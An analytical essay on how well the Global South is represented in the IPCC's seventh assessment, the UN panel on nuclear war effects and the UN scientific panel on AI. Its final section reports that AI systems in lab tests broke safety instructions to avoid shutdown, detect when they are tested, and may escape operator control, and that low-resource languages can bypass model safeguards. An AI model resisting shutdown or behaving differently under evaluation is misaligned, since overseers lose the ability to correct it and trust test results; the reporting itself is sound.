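On either measure, some countries do far better than others. Britain has 59 authors, Australia 34 and China 29, while the whole of Africa has about 70. *The Order of Scientific Assessment* reports that, across the first four assessments, author numbers for Australia and New Zealand were five times the world average, and links a country's numbers to how much its government invests in the selection. A government that advertises the posts and helps people apply will tend to get more of them, and poor countries have few staff to spare for that.

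At the panel's March 2026 session, India, Panama and Saudi Arabia argued that even a 50-50 split is unbalanced because developing countries are so numerous and large. They are right about population, since more than four-fifths of the world's people live in the Global South. But matching that share would be difficult while rich countries employ so many of the world's climate scientists.

### Training, reading and unpaid time

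Esteve Corbera and colleagues (2016) looked beyond nationality in the fifth assessment's report on cutting emissions, tracing where its authors had studied and worked and who had published with whom. American and British institutions dominated the authors' training, and a small group regularly wrote together. The researchers concluded that wider geographic participation may bring in fewer new viewpoints than people had assumed, which supports the doubts about using nationality as a stand-in for diversity of thought. However, the study covered only one working group, and Working Group II may well draw on a wider range of backgrounds.

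The panel's authors can also assess only published work. Eco-Business' *The lack of diversity in climate science research*, a republished Carbon Brief analysis, examined 100 highly cited climate papers and found that fewer than 1 per cent of their authors were based in Africa. The sample covers prominent research, which may differ from what the panel cites. Still, an African author who wants a chapter to reflect African conditions will find little African-led work among the best-known papers. Brazil and Samoa want the panel to deal better with Indigenous and local knowledge, much of which is never published in journals.

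The panel does not pay authors for their work. A professor at Imperial College London, which has 11 IPCC authors, can probably count the work as part of her job and download any paper she needs, but it is much harder for a lecturer with a heavy teaching load and no journal subscriptions. *Back to basics for the IPCC*, which former members of the working groups' support units wrote after their experience of the sixth cycle, recommends tackling the barriers to Southern authors.

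The panel has tried to help. Its chair, Jim Skea, has worked on agreements with publishers to give authors access to papers, and a trust fund supports the participation of scientists and officials from developing countries. ICTP's *Global climate excellence* describes a scheme, backed by the health charity Wellcome, that selected 57 early-career researchers from 28 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania to assist the chapter teams. Language has had less attention. In March, Burundi asked for the reports to be published in more languages. That same week, the secretariat issued its paper on the timetable dispute only in English, although the dispute is largely about whether developing countries can take part properly.

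### Four timetables

The Paris Agreement requires governments to review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake. The second stocktake ends at the COP33 climate conference in late 2028 and should guide national emissions targets and decisions on climate finance. In 2024 the working groups' co-chairs proposed publishing all three reports before the stocktake ends. Governments could not agree then or at any later session. In Addis Ababa in October 2026 they reduced seven options to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the remaining options.

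| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | First to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 4 months |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 9 months |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 14 months |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 6 months |

Options 1 and 4 would finish before COP33. Option 1 is a slightly revised version of the co-chairs' plan, and option 3 follows submissions from Saudi Arabia and India. Governments have argued over the timetable for several times as long as the gap between options 1 and 3, which is nine months for the report on impacts and ten months for the report on cutting emissions.

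The sixth assessment's three reports came out over almost eight months, between August 2021 and April 2022. Option 1 is considerably tighter than that, so the complaint about a squeezed schedule is reasonable. Option 3 is much looser, and the comparison does not show that reviewers need 14 months. Option 2 is the closest match, but it would deliver the last report after the stocktake.

The stocktake's technical phase, which comes before the final political decisions, ends in June 2028. Even under option 1, only the physical science report would be out by then. Antigua and Barbuda suggested publishing all three reports by April 2028, in time for the technical phase. But India pointed out that, according to the chair's own paper, finishing before June was no longer feasible.

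### Who asked for time and who asked for speed

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of a later finish, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. Much of their argument concerns the workload of officials as well as scientists. Governments review the drafts, and back-to-back reviews fall to the same few people, who also have to attend the UN climate talks. Kenya wanted no overlaps and more time for authors to deal with comments. Algeria, Tanzania and Zimbabwe made similar points. India also said that governments had not taken developing countries' concerns seriously in the sixth cycle, and that this had made the summaries harder to approve.

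The negotiating groups for small island states and the least developed countries, along with many rich countries, wanted all three reports by 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). In March the Cook Islands said the co-chairs' schedule already left enough time for review, and Belize, Palau, Samoa and Vanuatu agreed. These governments have some of the smallest civil services in the world, so their support counts against the claim that small ministries could not cope. Nepal added that the delay itself was making things harder for small delegations. After the Addis Ababa meeting, a Pacific climate envoy called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries were holding up science that could save lives.

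The least developed countries did not all follow their group's position. Tanzania, a member of the group, asked for more time. Burundi, also a member, warned against underestimating the risks to scientific quality, since vulnerable countries may base their adaptation plans on the reports. Chad valued the link to the stocktake but also wanted the panel to consider how much poor countries could review. Seychelles and Saudi Arabia had similarly disagreed over voting at the Green Climate Fund. A single delegate for the Global South, or even for its poorest members, would have had to represent conflicting positions on the timetable.

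Critics suspect that the dispute is about more than inclusion. An expert told Keating that missing the stocktake would be "used to weaken" the Paris process. Saudi Arabia and Russia, as large oil and gas exporters, have an obvious interest in a stocktake without a new report on cutting emissions. In March, Saudi Arabia and India also tried to remove an account of a workshop on tipping points, thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly or irreversibly. They said the panel had never approved the workshop and that the science was flawed. Removing the account would probably not have given overworked reviewers more time.

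The suspicion is much less plausible for Kenya, which gets most of its electricity from geothermal, hydro and wind power and has consistently asked for more time for reviews and no clashes with other meetings. Some governments could be using the inclusion argument to hide other motives while others mean it, so it would be a mistake to dismiss Kenya's complaint just because Saudi Arabia has made it too.

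### Whether inclusion caused the delay

The timetable dispute is the strongest support so far for the view that wide membership slows decisions. Most of the governments resisting the faster schedule are Southern, they say they are resisting it for the sake of inclusion, and the panel can't settle the timetable without them.

The panel completed six assessments with governments from every region taking part, so wide membership can't by itself explain why the seventh cycle has gone so much worse. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) describes how unusual the present deadlock is. Part of the difference seems to be the stocktake, which gives governments a political reason to care about a few months in the timetable. The sceptics could reply that earlier cycles ran smoothly because Southern governments had less say in them, and India's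 complaint about the sixth gives that some support. But an IPCC of only Northern states would still need Russia's agreement.

Both camps have used the consensus rule to block each other's proposals. In Bangkok in March 2026, India, Brazil, China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia supported a task group, open to every member, that would work on the timetable between sessions. Belgium, Chile, the Cook Islands, the Netherlands, Norway and Panama were among those who rejected the draft that included it. India and others then opposed a version without the task group, and the session ended with no decision.

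Replacing consensus with a vote, as the Green Climate Fund did, would probably settle the dates faster. Saudi Arabia instead wants to require consensus even for procedural decisions. Voting would give up a real advantage of consensus, because a government that has approved a summary line by line will find it harder to dispute the findings at the next climate conference. A compromise might be to keep consensus for the science and vote on the timetable.

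So far the dispute has not stopped the writing. The authors first met in Paris in December 2025, and the IPCC's *Progress with the timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026) lists further meetings planned for Santiago, Riyadh and Nassau in spring 2026. But the uncertainty makes it harder to volunteer. A scientist quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* said it was difficult to accept a nomination without knowing when the work would take place.

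The delay has also shut out some of the countries it was supposed to help. The February 2025 session in Hangzhou ran more than 30 hours past its scheduled end, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025), and some participants missed the final decisions. Only 106 of the 195 members were represented in Bangkok. The timetable wasn't on the draft agenda, and Antigua and Barbuda said that many absent island states would have had something to say if they had known it would come up.

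In Addis Ababa the dispute over the timetable spread to the budget, because some governments thought certain spending plans favoured one timetable. The panel, which depends on voluntary contributions, was already short of money. It spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025, and on its current path would run out of cash by the end of 2028. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists working on the new reports published an open letter warning about the funding and the timetable.

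The panel met online in early December 2026 to save the 2027 budget. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief for its *Q&A* (2026) on the session that fewer than ten had managed to. Kenya and Saudi Arabia had said in March that virtual meetings would put poorer countries at a disadvantage, and on this point they were clearly right.

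The meeting agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise". Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later finish have already got most of what they asked for, although the panel hasn't agreed to it.

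## The United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, with France, Russia and the United Kingdom voting against it. Like the climate panel, it reviews research and can only advise, but it has 21 members rather than hundreds. It will write a single report, due in 2027, and governments will not have to approve a summary line by line. Most of the countries that voted for the panel have no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war between other states could cause food shortages in many of them.

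### Hunger in countries outside the war

Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years, because there is no rain in the stratosphere to wash it out. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) describes how the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the effect on crops, pasture and fisheries. In their smallest scenario, a war between India and Pakistan, global calorie production fell by 7 per cent within five years. In a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, it fell by about 90 per cent within three to four years.

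The worst crop losses were in the middle and high latitudes, including in big exporters such as Russia and the United States. If those countries kept their remaining food at home, importers in Africa and the Middle East would lose supplies even where their own fields did fairly well. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled trade in four crops that provide about 60 per cent of the calories people eat. They found that most countries could lose the vast majority of their imports because of the soot from a major India–Pakistan war.

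The poorest countries would have the fewest ways to cope. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Asal, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) designed diets costing less than a dollar a day from foods that people could still produce with little sunlight, such as seaweed and protein grown from microbes. Even if the world produced enough calories, low-income countries would need continued trade and a lot of food aid to prevent widespread starvation. The diets were also short of vitamins D and E, zinc and selenium, both at the start and later on. Seaweed and microbial protein contain many of the missing nutrients, but people probably couldn't eat enough of them without extensive processing. Asal and colleagues suggest that low-income countries learn to produce such foods, or sign agreements in advance for food and supplements. Otherwise they would depend on the goodwill of richer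 countries that were also in trouble.

Scientists disagree about how bad the famine would be. *Extinction of the human species* cites Xia's estimates of more than 2 billion deaths from an India–Pakistan war and more than 5 billion from a war between the United States and Russia. It also cites Jon Reisner and colleagues, modellers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who expect the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. Xia's death tolls assume that food trade stops completely and that people adapt only a little. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research finding that many or even all of the famine deaths could be prevented if trade continued and farmers and governments adapted quickly. The number of people who starved in a country outside the war would therefore depend partly on how much soot rose and partly on whether exporters kept selling food.

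Some of the slower harm would fall on nuclear powers. Soot also damages the ozone layer, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the extra ultraviolet light could cause more than 75,000 skin-cancer deaths in some scenarios. After a small war, Russia, the United States and China would have some of the highest numbers of these deaths. Famine would kill far more people than skin cancer.

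### How the study reached the General Assembly

According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), the idea for the panel came from scientific advisers to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The physicist Zia Mian, who co-chaired the advisers, argued that an impartial study would be especially important for countries that had never done their own "but would be innocent bystanders in any nuclear war". Mian wanted these countries to have information about the risk, which is close to the familiar argument that people exposed to a risk deserve a say in it.

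Ireland and New Zealand proposed Resolution 79/238, the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). Both have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but they called their text "deliberately treaty-agnostic" and narrowed the panel's task after consulting other governments, according to the *Joint statement on behalf of Ireland and New Zealand* (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade). The resolution limits the panel to the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from local to planetary scale and from the first days to decades later, including the effects on agriculture and the world economy.

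The Secretary-General appoints the 21 members in their personal capacity, after a public call for candidates. Governments, scientific institutions and individuals can put names forward. The resolution makes "leading scientific expertise" the basis for selection, "while ensuring impartiality, and equitable geographical and gender balance". It sets no regional quotas like those for the climate panel's bureau. The UN's panel on AI has similar rules.

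### Who voted for it

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *In 78 Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts on Nuclear Weapons*. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted no. China voted yes, and the other five nuclear-armed states (India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States) abstained. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. The United States did not vote this time, and the other nuclear-armed states voted as they had in committee.

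Britain's disarmament ambassador, David Riley, said in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that the world had long known the facts, that the panel could not produce "new" evidence and that its aims were vague. He is right that a panel isn't needed to show that nuclear war would be terrible. But the dispute over soot is about whether a regional war would starve a few people or a few billion, and the last UN study of the subject dates from 1988.

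In the UN General Assembly's roll call, more than 100 developing countries voted in favour and none voted against. Only five of the 29 countries that abstained belong to the G77: India, Nicaragua, North Korea, Oman and Pakistan. Twenty belong to NATO, whose members rely on American nuclear weapons for part of their defence. But nine other NATO members, including Germany and Italy, voted yes, even though France and Britain had reportedly lobbied their allies to vote no. A country's vote seems to have depended more on whether it or an ally had nuclear weapons than on whether it was rich or poor.

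Countries in the South therefore do not form a single side on this risk. Modellers often use a war between India and Pakistan as their example of a regional conflict. Bangladesh, which voted for the panel, borders India and would have no part in the decision to fight. A delegate in a shared seat for South Asia would have to represent both the countries that might fight and neighbours like Bangladesh. China is a further complication because it has nuclear weapons but sided with most of the countries that do not.

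Twenty-five countries did not vote in the full Assembly, and 23 of them were developing countries, including Malawi, Mozambique and Tuvalu. The vote took place on Christmas Eve, which may explain some of the absences.

### Who got the 21 places

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) opened the call for candidates on 3 February 2025 and closed it on 1 March. Candidates needed a doctorate, at least ten years' experience and articles in peer-reviewed journals, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Less than four weeks is a short time for news of the call to reach a university in Bamako or Port Moresby. But scientists could nominate themselves, so a government that disliked the panel could not keep them off it by refusing to forward their names. Andrew Haines, a professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, became vice-chair even though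 Britain had voted against the panel.

The Secretary-General announced the members in July. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* gives their posts but not their nationalities, so the count below is based on the institution named for each person.

| Region | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2 | Nigeria, South Africa |
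| Latin America | 3 | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico |
| Developing Asia | 4 | Bangladesh, China, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| Europe | 5 | Austria (2), France, Ireland, United Kingdom |
| North America | 3 | United States (3) |
| Other developed Asia-Pacific | 4 | Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea |

Nine of the panel's 21 members, or 43 per cent, are in the Global South, almost the same share as among the next climate assessment's authors. Seven of these nine are in countries that belong to the G20 group of large economies. Austria has as many members as all of Africa, and the Pacific and Caribbean islands have none, though some Pacific islanders live with the effects of nuclear tests. Nine of the 21 members are women.

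The two African members have expertise relevant to famine. Thobela Nkukwana of the University of Pretoria works on animal nutrition and food security, and Rabia Sa'id of Bayero University in Kano is an atmospheric physicist. The members chose Ana María Cetto, a physicist at Mexico's national university, as their chair. She was a deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency from 2003 to 2010, so she knows how UN bodies work.

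Six members are based in nuclear-armed states: three in the United States and one each in Britain, China and France (at the WHO's cancer research agency). Two of the six work for institutions that design nuclear weapons: Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos, and Zhao Wuwen, who directs a strategic studies centre at the China Academy of Engineering Physics. Georgiy Stenchikov, listed under a Saudi university, did research in the Soviet Union on the climatic effects of nuclear war, according to his biography in UNODA's *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war*. The panel therefore includes an early nuclear winter researcher and a scientist from Los Alamos, whose modellers are among the sceptics. If the two can agree on a range for the amount of soot, governments will find it harder to dismiss the result as the work of campaigners.

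No panel member is based in India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel or North Korea. The lack of members in India and Pakistan matters because the panel will probably have to consider a war between them, and local scientists would know more about what would burn in Lahore or Delhi and how people there get their food.

The panel may since have lost one of its Southern members. The biographies cover only 20 people and leave out Arlene Alves dos Reis of Brazil's nuclear energy commission. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also spoke of "twenty members" in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). UNODA's main page on the panel still gives the number as 21.

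### A budget for video calls

The United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), a cost estimate with the same title as the resolution, puts the panel's costs at $61,400 for 2025, $109,800 for 2026 and $128,900 for 2027. Most of this roughly $300,000 is for documents and video calls. The video service has no interpretation, so members have to follow discussions in a shared language. The only travel in the estimate is Cetto's, at $9,500 a year. The UN General Assembly's budget committee then asked officials to try to cover the 2025 costs from existing budgets.

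Members are unpaid, and the resolution requires them to meet only online. They met in person for the first time in September 2025 because Ireland and New Zealand paid for it, as Nakamitsu (2025) acknowledged in *Remarks at the First Meeting of the Independent Scientific Panel*. Any country can contribute, but so far the panel seems to have relied heavily on these two sponsors. Both have clear views on disarmament, which makes the panel easy for opponents to criticize, though there is no sign that either country has tried to influence the findings.

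The more serious problem is that the panel may commission new studies, including modelling, but the UN estimate contains no money for them. If Southern members wanted to know how long Senegal's rice stocks would last after Asian exporters closed their ports, they would need a UN agency or a volunteer to do the work, or a donor to pay for it. The resolution calls on the World Food Programme and other agencies to supply data and studies. Without such help, the report will have to rely on existing research, much of it from universities in the United States and Europe.

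### Progress by late 2026

At their first meeting, the members set up three working groups, which Cetto (2025) described to the disarmament committee in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*. The first covers blast, fire, radiation and climate, the second covers direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and the third covers knock-on effects on economies, infrastructure and government. The third group's work could be especially useful to importing countries, because the famine estimates depend heavily on what happens to trade.

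The groups planned to meet every two to three weeks. In April 2026 the panel held a consultation in New York with governments, scientists and civil society. Some participants wanted the panel to hear more from Indigenous people, affected communities and younger researchers, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*. UNODA scheduled a five-day session in Geneva for September. The work was still under way in November, when the scientists' organisation Pugwash called for a parallel effort to get the findings into policy in *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

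The panel started late. UNODA had told candidates to be available from March 2025, but the Secretary-General did not appoint the members until July. The delay came before the members had met, so disagreements between members from different regions cannot have caused it. The deadline is still 2027, less than three years after the resolution.

Majority voting also helped, because three nuclear powers, Britain, France and Russia, opposed the panel and could have blocked it under the climate panel's consensus rule. The disadvantage is that no nuclear power will have agreed to the findings, and those three can say they never wanted the report.

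### What advice can change

The panel has no power to remove warheads or release grain, so its influence on nuclear-armed states will depend on persuasion. Masao Tomonaga, a panel member and doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki as a child, told reporters that the panel hoped "to influence nuclear states" through science, according to The Japan Times.

Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to pursue disarmament, so there is some precedent for such research influencing governments. The world's arsenals have since shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads to about 12,500, though in large part because the Cold War ended and the weapons were expensive. Governments already have access to most of the studies the panel will review, and several are expanding their arsenals anyway.

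The report seems more likely to change how countries outside the war prepare. Few poor countries have the climate and crop models to estimate their own losses. With figures from a UN panel, a food ministry in Kenya could justify a larger grain reserve, or a group of importers could ask exporters to promise not to cut them off completely. For that, the report would need to give results for individual countries or small regions under different trade policies, since a global death toll would be of little use to the ministry.

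The panel's figures will go out of date as arsenals, populations and trade change, but the resolution provides for no update after 2027. Ireland and New Zealand described the study as a "one-time effort".

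## The United Nations scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, eight months after it created the panel on nuclear war. The AI panel has 40 members, reports every year and presents its findings at a new annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules or distribute funding, and the Assembly limited both to non-military AI. More than half of the panel's members are nationals of developing countries.

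### Counting the countries left out

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023, proposed both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* page, the advisory body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, served in a personal capacity and finished their work within a year.

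*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major AI initiatives. The seven were the OECD and G20 AI principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, and declarations from the Global Partnership on AI, the G7, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
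|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia-Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The choice of initiatives affected the result. Because one of them was a statement by G7 ministers, no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven. The Advisory Body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which would have brought in most of the 118. But the count seems fair for the Advisory Body's purpose, which was to find out who took part outside the UN. According to draft slides published by UNCTAD, the 118 included nine of the top 60 AI nations, so the countries missing from the initiatives included a few with substantial AI activity as well as many with very little.

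The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office inside the UN. Governments adopted reduced versions of the panel and the dialogue. The Advisory Body had wanted the panel to publish research digests every quarter, and the dialogue to meet twice a year and let governments share news of AI incidents they had struggled to handle. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, and its terms don't mention incidents.

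### What became of the fund

The Advisory Body wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by paying for basic computing power, data and skills. Governments did not create the fund. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the idea into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorted countries into five tiers by their AI capacity. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. In the two lowest tiers, returns are often too low to attract enough private investment, so initial funding would have to come from a country's own budget, philanthropy or aid.

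Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and set a target of $3 billion. In a speech published by the United Nations, he described this as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. The target is also slightly less than the amount the Green Climate Fund's board approved in 2025 alone. In July 2026 the scientific panel was still calling the fund a proposal. Governments had created the panel and the Global Dialogue, which cost them very little, but not the fund, which would have sent money to poorer countries. The G77 has no votes over AI money like those it has at the climate funds.

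### The terms of resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and write one report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

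After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends panel members and the General Assembly appoints them. He has to consider expertise, geographical and gender balance, and representation of countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer.

The UN has to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", so neither came with a new budget. The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute, including by paying travel costs for people from developing countries, and says that contributions should be public. An official from Malawi may therefore need a donor's support to attend the Dialogue.

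Developing countries had wanted governments to be more involved in the panel. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc asked for a larger role in nominating experts and for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer states "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the panel.

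Both sides had a reasonable case. If Zambia's government nominates a panel member, Zambian officials at least know whom to contact, which gives them some of the formal representation that Pitkin described. But governments have used their powers over the climate panel to delay its work for years, and a government that dislikes a finding on AI could do the same. Richer states probably also found it easier to support independence, because an open competition based on expertise favours people who trained or work at well-funded universities.

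The resulting compromise leaned towards the richer states. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and governments have no say over the text. Governments also failed to agree on detailed principles for the panel's work and, according to Oweke, settled for a vague resolution. The AI panel's members had to work out their own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval while writing their first report, whereas the climate panel's member governments decide these rules for it.

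Governments had also been unwilling to have the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies support the panel, and wanted to draw on several UN agencies. But according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO.

### The vote and the American objection

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats during a five-week call in September and October 2025. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed all of Guterres's choices by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

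The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating both bodies pass without a vote.

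Ukraine abstained because of the panel's Russian member, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

Two Americans serve on the panel despite the US government's objection, since members don't represent their governments. The objection may matter more for the panel's access to information. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and the American companies that build the most capable models decide what outsiders learn about them. A hostile US government is unlikely to press those companies to share information with the UN.

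### Forty members by passport and by workplace

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives each member's nationality and a short biography. The table counts members by nationality and then by the location of their main post.

| UN regional group | By nationality | By main workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 6 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
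| Western Europe and others | 15 | 21 |
| Unclear or split between regions | 0 | 6 |

The "Western Europe and others" group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. UNCTAD classifies Türkiye as a developing country, and by its classification 21 of the panel's 40 members are nationals of developing countries. At least six of those 21 have their main post in a richer country, and four of the six are African. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is in Zurich and Rita Orji of Nigeria is in Canada. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg, though he also co-founded an AI centre at a university in his native Burkina Faso.

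That leaves between 10 and 15 members working in developing countries, or 38 per cent at most. The nuclear war panel's 43 per cent was also based on members' institutions, so the AI panel has the lower share on the same measure, even though it looks more Southern by nationality.

The limit of two members per nationality works as intended, but it does not restrict where members work. Although two members are American citizens, at least seven have their main post in the United States, compared with three or four in all of Africa. Princeton and ETH Zurich each employ two members, the maximum allowed per employer. Four members are nationals of least developed countries, but only one of them, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda, has her main post in such a country.

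It probably helps this panel that a member like Dieng can use better computers at Princeton than in Dakar and meet the people who build the most advanced systems. But much of the benefit of her seat goes to a Northern university, as with the climate panel's authors.

### A first report in three months

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 by video. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report covering seven areas, including economics, education, human rights and security.

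The panel warned that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It described two main ways this could happen. In the first, people with little training use AI to carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology. In the second, AI agents, which take actions to pursue goals with little supervision, escape their operators' control. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also detect when they are being tested, so good test results may not predict how they will behave later. The panel concluded that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

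The evidence is most concrete for hacking, where the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after Mozilla started using advanced models to look for flaws.

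The report gives biological weapons much less attention. The panel accepted that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered agents, but listed the size of the risk among the things science does not yet understand. It also excluded military uses of such weapons because of the limit in the resolution. It gave no probability for a pandemic or a loss of control, so the report is of little help to a government comparing these risks with, say, nuclear war.

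The concerns of developing countries appear in most of the report. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI works well in only a small fraction of them. Some 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, and machine translation in that language has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". The panel also warned that most research on AI's economic effects comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so policies based on it may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

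The report doesn't show who proposed which passage, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from Southern members. Nationality may be a poor guide to who proposed what. Anna Korhonen, a Finnish panel member who works at Cambridge, co-wrote the main study behind the language figures, and Ressa, the co-chair from a developing country, spoke of risks "to our species" in the United Nations (2026) press release.

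### Where safety and access conflict

Southern concerns do not seem to have displaced catastrophic risk in the report. The Assembly asked for an assessment of the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and the panel tried to cover all three in under 50 pages. Catastrophic risk shares that space with school tutoring, chatbot companions, deepfakes, electricity use and the productivity of office workers. Many of these topics concern rich countries at least as much as poor ones.

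The two sets of concerns sometimes support each other. Research cited by the panel shows that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. This harms speakers of those languages and could also give someone planning an attack a way around a model's safeguards. A tester who speaks Amharic or Quechua could therefore find dangers that an English-speaking safety team would miss.

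Open models create a conflict between national control of AI and preventing misuse. The panel wrote that models with downloadable weights have a "sovereignty advantage", because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer can't cut off access. Developers in the Global South have adapted such models for farming and medical imaging. But in its comparison of model types, the panel also wrote that a developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse once the weights are public. If a future open model could help design a pathogen, restricting it would protect everyone but also take away the kind of AI that poorer countries can most easily control. The panel called for safety tests before release and left the choice to governments.

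Restricting closed models raises a similar problem. After the discoveries of April 2026, companies gave the most capable hacking models only to selected partners, so that the partners could repair widely used software before attackers found the flaws. That was probably sensible, and users everywhere benefit when a partner fixes a program like Firefox. But a bank in Nairobi that runs its own mobile money software benefits much less unless a partner checks its code.

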